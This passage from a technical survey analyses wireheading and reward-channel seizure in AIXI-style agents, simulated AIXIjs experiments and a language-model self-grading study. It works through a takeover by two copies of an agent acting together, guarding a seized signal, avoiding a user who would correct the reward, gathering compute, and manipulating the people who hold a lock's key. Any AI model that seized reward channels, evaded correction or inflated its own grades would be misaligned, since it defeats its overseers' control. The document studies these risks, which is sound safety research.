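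A simplicity prior links the choices of similar agents. If an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two copies of it takes little more than 1,000 bits to describe, while a universe with two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000. An agent with this prior can treat its own action as evidence of what a similar agent will do.

The standard illustration is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. But an agent that knows its opponent is a copy expects both of them to choose the same action, so it compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates.

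In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, two copies of an agent can discover that they are similar by playing repeatedly. Each cares only about the current round. It initially gives probability $\alpha$ to the other being a copy, and the remaining probability to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior.

1. At first, both defect. After $k$ rounds, a copy would certainly have matched every action, while an independent opponent would have done so with some smaller probability $m_k$.
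2. The odds that the opponent is a copy are therefore $\alpha$ to $(1-\alpha)\,m_k$.
3. Cooperating gains 1 against a copy and loses 1 against an independent opponent, so the agent cooperates once the odds are better than even.

If $\alpha$ is 0.2, both agents switch to cooperating when $m_k$ falls below 0.25. They never switch if the prior gives a probability of at least 0.25 to opponents that always defect when the other player does.

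### Would they share a reward channel?

The paper does not discuss reward channels, so the answer is an inference from its planning rule. In the channel game, when a fight reduces the total reward by 0.5, two ordinary reflective agents both seize the channel and expect 0.25 each, although sharing would give them 0.5 each.

Against a copy, an embedded agent gains 0.25 by holding back. Against an independent rival, it loses 0.25 by holding back if the rival seizes and 0.5 if the rival yields. If it expects an independent rival to seize, it therefore holds back when the probability that its rival is a copy is above one half. If it expects an independent rival to yield, that probability must be above two thirds. If a fight reduces the total reward by only 0.1, holding back gains just 0.05 against a copy, and the probability must be above 0.9 even if the agent expects an independent rival to seize.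 Agents are thus most likely to hold back when a fight would destroy much of the reward.

Similarity can also stop the race to build guards. An agent that believes its rival is a copy of itself expects 50 if neither builds a guard and 41 if both do, so it doesn't build one. If the agent is unsure, not building is the better choice only when the probability that the rival is a copy is at least about 0.31 if an independent rival would build, or about 0.73 if it wouldn't.

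These agents need not reach such an outcome. In repeated games, the convergence theorem shows that they reach a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best given its beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. A stronger result, in which the agents also share beliefs about actions they don't take, requires them all to start from the same mixture, which is unlikely for systems from competing developers. In general environments, where the agents must also learn how rewards arise, the paper proves that any set of deterministic policies is an equilibrium under some beliefs. For example, an agent may never try sharing because it believes that sharing leads to disaster. The equilibrium concept alone is therefore not enough to predict whether agents will fight over a channel.

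Agents can also cooperate without having beliefs about whole universes. The paper shows that a traditional agent can reach the same cooperation if it gives enough weight to an environment that copies its actions. This belief is wrong about the cause, because the opponent is a separate agent, but nothing the agent experiences contradicts it. Wyeth similarly finds that, with a reflective oracle, Self-AIXI's separate beliefs about itself and its environment match the joint beliefs of self-reflective AIXI up to a constant factor. Whether the agents cooperate therefore depends mainly on how much weight their priors give to similarity.

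This restraint would not extend to people. An agent has little reason to treat its own choice as evidence of what a human operator will do, so it expects to gain from seizing a channel that people control whenever it can win. Recognizing a similar agent can make such a takeover easier. Suppose a takeover succeeds only if two agents act at the same moment, and each agent values success at 1, failure at 0 and staying put at 0.5. An agent that thinks an independent partner would join in with a probability of 0.1 stays put. If it thinks its partner has a 0.8 probability of being a copy of itself, it expects the takeover to succeed with a probability of 0.82 (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), and it acts.

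## AIXI approximations with limited planning

The agents in the previous sections rely on an oracle or unlimited search. Practical programs must plan with limited computation, and researchers have tested a few on simple reward channels. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) tested approximations of AIXI that could alter their own parts. They knew of only one earlier wireheading experiment, a demonstration included with the software they used.

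### Moving AIXI's parts into the environment

Majha and colleagues start from AIXI and move its parts, one after another, into the environment, where the agent's actions can affect them. They call the resulting agents partially embedded agents. For each agent they draw a causal diagram, where an arrow from one part to another means the first can influence the second. The agent can gain from altering a part only if a chain of arrows leads from that part to the reward.

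If a cleaning robot's reward depends on how much dirt is in the room, covering its camera does not increase the reward, because the dirt is still there. No arrow leads from the observation to the reward. If the reward depends instead on how much dirt the camera sees, there is such an arrow, and covering the camera increases the reward. Majha and colleagues consider the second case the realistic one, since any real reward mechanism has to observe the world in some way.

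| Part of the agent | Effect of altering it | When the agent can gain | Simulated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Every reward is the maximum | In all the diagrams | Yes |
| Reward function | Every state earns the maximum | In all the diagrams that include it | Yes |
| Observation | The agent always sees whatever earns most | If reward depends on observations | Yes |
| Observation function | Every state looks like the one that earns most | If reward depends on observations | Yes |
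| Belief | The agent believes whatever earns most | If reward depends on beliefs | No |
| Rule for updating beliefs | Every observation supports that belief | If reward depends on beliefs | No |

Altering the observation function has the same effect as using Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) caution in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that such diagrams can rule out a motive for tampering but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing can depend on another. For example, an agent whose reward function already gives every state the maximum reward has no reason to alter it. They also note that an agent needs its observations to choose actions. If the reward depends on the same observations, this need partly offsets the gain from faking them.

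The belief rows are the most disputed. Bill Hibbard proposed computing the reward from the agent's model of the world, because a robot doesn't start believing the room is clean when it closes its eyes. Majha and colleagues answer that the robot could edit the memory that stores its belief or replace the routine that updates it. They are unsure whether this could happen to an agent that updates its beliefs perfectly.

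According to Everitt and colleagues, the outcome depends on which beliefs the agent uses to judge its plans. If the robot judges a plan to edit its memory by the edited belief, it expects a clean room, but if it uses its present model, it expects a dirty room and little reward. An agent that judges plans by its present model, and plans as though it will keep that model, has no motive to change it. This holds only if the reward function is fixed and interprets the beliefs correctly, and the model influences the world only through the agent's actions.

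The same paper contains an example of protection without wireheading. The designers want an agent to collect diamonds, but its reward function wrongly rewards rocks until the agent visits a user who corrects the function. An ordinary reward learner changes the function so that rocks and diamonds both count, and collects both. An agent that judges the future by its present reward function, and foresees that a corrected function would change its later actions, leaves the function alone but also avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. The agent loses nothing by avoiding the user, so the example shows a motive for protection but not how much the agent would give up for it.

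### Simulated wireheading

Majha and colleagues used software that runs approximations of AIXI in a web browser. *AIXIjs* (Aslanides, 2017) describes its standard experiment. The agent moves around a grid of 10 by 10 tiles, one of which holds a dispenser that gives a reward of 100 with a probability of 0.75 at each step. Each move carries a penalty of 1. The agent knows the map but not the dispenser's location. Its hypotheses differ only in where the dispenser is, so it is far from a universal agent. It chooses each action by Monte Carlo tree search, simulating about 600 possible futures of six steps each and picking the action that leads to the best ones.

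For the wireheading demonstration, Aslanides added a blue tile. Once the agent steps on it, every later reward is the largest number the software allows, about $10^{16}$. The agent at first explored normally. When the blue tile came within its six-step horizon, it stopped looking for the dispenser and went straight to the tile, after which it did nothing useful.

Majha and colleagues kept this version and added three more, in which the blue tile alters the reward function, the observation or the observation function. Their grids had between 7 and 20 tiles per side. The agents wireheaded in all four versions, as expected from the diagrams. Agents with little computing power sometimes missed the opportunity, but they wireheaded consistently once the planning horizon was long enough. The paper doesn't give success rates for different horizons.

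A weak planner misses the tile because there are too many possible plans to sample. The following estimate is an inference from the standard settings. With five actions, there are $5^6 = 15{,}625$ sequences of six steps. If the tile is six steps away along a single route and the agent samples 600 sequences at random, it has about a 4% chance of finding the tile. If the tile is three steps away, the chance is over 99%. The real planner concentrates on promising sequences, but no sequence looks promising until a sample has reached the tile.

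Another experiment by Aslanides shows that an agent may miss the better plan even when its planning horizon is long enough to include the plan's reward. The agent could take a reward of 4 at every step, or go without for several steps and collect 1,000 every sixth step. Although it knew the environment exactly, it never found the better plan when it looked fewer than six steps ahead. With a longer horizon, it found the plan reliably only when the setting that balances exploring new plans against refining good ones was in the right range.

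Limited planning affects Thompson samplers even more. Their convergence theorem suggested that they would eventually test the reward channel. But if a sampler with a short horizon draws a hypothesis that places the reward farther away than it can plan, it has no reason to go there. None of the 50 Thompson samplers that Aslanides ran found the dispenser within the first 50 steps.

These simulations test only planning. The agent apparently already knew what the blue tile did, since it knew everything about the map except the dispenser's location and went straight to a tile it had never tried. The simulations therefore omit the step in Cohen's argument where the agent works out what its reward depends on. Aslanides also reports that agents that seek out improbable observations collected more reward than the AIXI approximation. This result is unexplained, and he could not rule out a bug, which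 calls for some caution about the software.

### Why a short horizon separates wireheading from protection

In these simulations, no person, fault or rival could restore the original reward, so the agents had nothing to protect the altered signal from. The results are therefore evidence about wireheading, but not about whether agents would protect their reward channel.

The size of the reward also made wireheading unusually attractive. Even if the tile had worked with a probability of only one in a trillion, its expected reward would have been about 10,000 per step, compared with 75 from the dispenser. The next calculations are also inferences, and they use the smaller numbers of the running example. Suppose honest work gives a reward of 0.6 per step, and seizing the channel takes $d$ unrewarded steps but then gives a reward of 1 per step. If we ignore discounting, an agent that looks $m$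 steps ahead compares $m-d$ with $0.6m$, so it seizes the channel only if $m$ is more than $2.5d$. With a horizon of six steps, it does so only if seizing the channel takes at most two steps.

Protection requires a much longer horizon. In the idle-or-protect example, an agent that ignores everything beyond its horizon prefers protecting to idling only if it looks at least 81 steps ahead. Aslanides lists typical horizons of 2 to 12. An agent with such a horizon could seize a channel within easy reach and then leave it unguarded.

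This agent ignores all rewards beyond its planning horizon, whereas the $k$-step planners still counted them. A short horizon therefore makes it careless about every danger.

Hutter had earlier expected AIXI to refuse the blue tile in some circumstances. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007), he considered an agent that has no people to manipulate and whose reward serves its survival. He wrote that such an agent could hack its reward but would probably resist, as most people avoid hard drugs, because hacking is unlikely to help it survive in the long term.

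Whether Hutter's expectation is right depends on how risky the hacked signal is. In the running example, an unguarded hacked signal is worth more than honest work only if the risk of losing it is below about 0.0067 per step. His expectation is therefore plausible if the risk is higher and the agent cannot reduce it. If the agent can guard the signal, it can have both the hacked signal and a long future. Hutter later argued for this outcome in his paper with Cohen and Osborne.

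### A definition of vulnerability to wireheading

Majha and colleagues also propose a definition of wireheading based on what an agent does and not on how it represents its reward. They call an agent dualistic if its actions can influence only the ordinary state of the world, and partially embedded if its actions can also influence parts such as its reward function. For an environment $q$, let $\Pi_D(q)$ be the policies of the dualistic agent and $\Pi_P(q)$ those of the partially embedded one. The partially embedded agent is wirehead-vulnerable if

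$$\Pi_D(q) \neq \Pi_P(q)$$

in every environment where neither set includes all possible policies. It is strongly wirehead-vulnerable if the two sets have no policy in common. A vulnerable agent may sometimes wirehead, and a strongly vulnerable one always does. Majha and colleagues say that they don't yet know a reliable way to tell the two apart.

They acknowledge that the definition may also cover some helpful behavior, such as an agent improving its own observation function to learn more about the world. The definition includes the act of wireheading but appears to leave out efforts to protect the result. For example, an agent that builds a wall around its altered signal acts only on the ordinary state of the world, as a dualistic agent could.

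They conjecture that every misalignment between an agent's goals and its designers' goals is either wireheading or specification gaming, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the reward function without altering anything. Their example of specification gaming is a program playing a boat-racing game that circled one spot to collect a stray reward and never finished the race. The conjecture seems to leave out trained systems whose own objective differs from the reward. Everitt and colleagues call this problem inner alignment and set it aside.

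### A limit on time and program length

AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI from the overheating debate, shows what limited computation does in theory. It chooses among programs that have at most $l$ bits and run for at most $t$ computing steps per turn. Each program proposes an action and claims a value for its plan. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the procedure:

1. Generate every string of a fixed length and keep those that are proofs that some program never claims more than its plan is worth under AIXI's mixture.
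2. Discard the programs that are longer than $l$ bits.
3. At each turn, run all the remaining programs. Any program that runs out of time gets a claim of 0.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim.

Hutter proves that AIXItl's claimed value is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. AIXItl takes about $2^l \times t$ computing steps per turn, so raising the length limit from 20 to 40 bits multiplies the steps by about a million. *Resource Bounded Machines* (2013) argues that AIXItl therefore can't make timely decisions in interesting real-world settings. However, an agent can be computable without these fixed limits. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) describes computable agents that have no limit on program length and consider only programs certain to finish.

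None of these papers applies the limits to reward seizure, so what follows is inference. A program that seizes and guards the channel must fit into $l$ bits and be able to justify a high value within $t$ steps. Suppose honest work is worth 60 and its program can justify a value of 55 in that time. Seizing and guarding the channel is worth 74, but its program can justify only 40. AIXItl then works honestly, whereas AIXI would seize the channel. With a larger $t$, the seizure program might be able to justify a value of 60, and AIXItl would then follow it.

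AIXItl may also abandon a takeover it has begun, because it can follow a different program at every turn. Hutter compares this to finishing another player's chess game, where it is hard to continue that player's strategy. Suppose that halfway through, the takeover is still worth 80, but the program carrying it out can now justify only 50, while another program can justify 55 for going back to work. AIXItl switches, although this leaves it worse off.

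Limited computation also makes some barriers effective. Hutter notes that AIXI can learn to decrypt a message from very little data, whereas in practice AIXItl could not factor the large number on which a common encryption method relies. AIXItl therefore could not break a cryptographic lock on the reward channel, though AIXI could. AIXItl could still get around the lock by manipulating or threatening the people who hold the key, and Hutter expects any sufficiently intelligent agent to be able to do this.

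A bounded agent can also meet opponents that predict it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves by contradiction that AIXI is not computable. If AIXI were computable, a computable environment could simulate its policy, give a reward of 0 as long as the agent followed it, and give a reward of 1 after the first deviation. AIXI would learn to predict the zeros and so deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction. For any computable agent, such an environment exists. By inference, guards with enough computing power to run the agent's program could anticipate every move it makes against them. But running AIXItl takes an enormous amount of computation, so their advantage is mostly theoretical.

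### When computing power is worth acquiring

Unlike AIXI, a program with limited planning can often gain from more computing power. In Aslanides's experiments, an agent that simulated very few futures never found the dispenser, but performance approached the best possible as the number of simulations rose. *Resource Bounded Machines* lists energy, input and time as limited resources and pairs each with an activity for obtaining more.

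The idle-or-protect numbers can be used to estimate when more hardware is worth buying, though this is an inference. Suppose honest work is again worth 60 and control of the channel 100, but the agent cannot find a plan for taking control with its present computing power. Buying more takes ten unrewarded steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the purchase is worthwhile if it gives the agent more than about a 16% chance of finding a plan. The agent must plan the purchase with its existing computing power, but that is probably easier than planning the takeover.

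AIXItl cannot raise its own limits on computation time ($t$) and program length ($l$), because they are defined as constants. It could still gain from building a faster computer in its environment and reading the results as observations. In Orseau and Ring's space-time embedded model, extra hardware can improve the agent's program directly. Limited computation therefore delays the takeover but gives the agent another reason to gather resources.

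### Language models that grade their own work

A more recent experiment used language models, which learn from reward without the explicit planning of the AIXI approximations. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, first prove a condition under which manipulating the reward is always the best choice. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the proof makes three assumptions:

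- One action, the manipulation, gives an expected reward of 1 whatever the state of the world.
- No honest action gives an expected reward above some limit $r$, which is less than 1.
- The manipulation is available in every state.

Manipulating at every step is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest possible total. One honest step followed by the best possible behavior is worth at most $r + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the honest step loses at least $1-r$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $r = 0.6$, manipulating at every step is worth 100, and taking one honest step first is worth at most 99.6.

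This holds for every discount factor, even 0. Cohen's argument required a long horizon because the agent first had to experiment, but here the manipulation takes one step and the agent already knows its effect. The third assumption also means that nobody can take the manipulation away, so the agent has nothing to protect.

Africa and Ting then trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. In the first of three conditions, the reward was an external score of the answer. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward. Training lasted 500 rounds and made outputs more likely when their reward was above a running average.

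The effect was largest for summaries. When Llama's own grade was its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. When the reward was an external score, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when the grade had no effect, so more than half of the inflation was overconfidence that occurred without an incentive. On the film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, inflation was only about 0.20 when the grade was the reward.

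Mistral's arithmetic accuracy stayed at about 0.75 while it inflated its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward. But correct answers earned no reward in this condition, so a simpler explanation is that training did not push Mistral to get worse at arithmetic.

The experiment shows that training by reward can produce a simple form of wireheading when the reward is one of the model's own outputs. It provides little evidence about universal agents, which would have to infer that a reward channel exists and plan how to reach it. The models needed neither ability, because training made high grades more common whether or not they represented the link between grade and reward. The result therefore doesn't settle Turner and Cohen's dispute over whether trained systems aim at reward. One test would be to tell a trained model that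 low grades now earn the reward and see whether it changes its grades without further training.

Africa and Ting describe their study as small, with two models of modest size and one very simple kind of manipulation. They conclude that separating the grade from the reward removes the immediate incentive to inflate the grade. But they warn that more capable models might inflate their grades anyway, for example to influence whether people deploy them.
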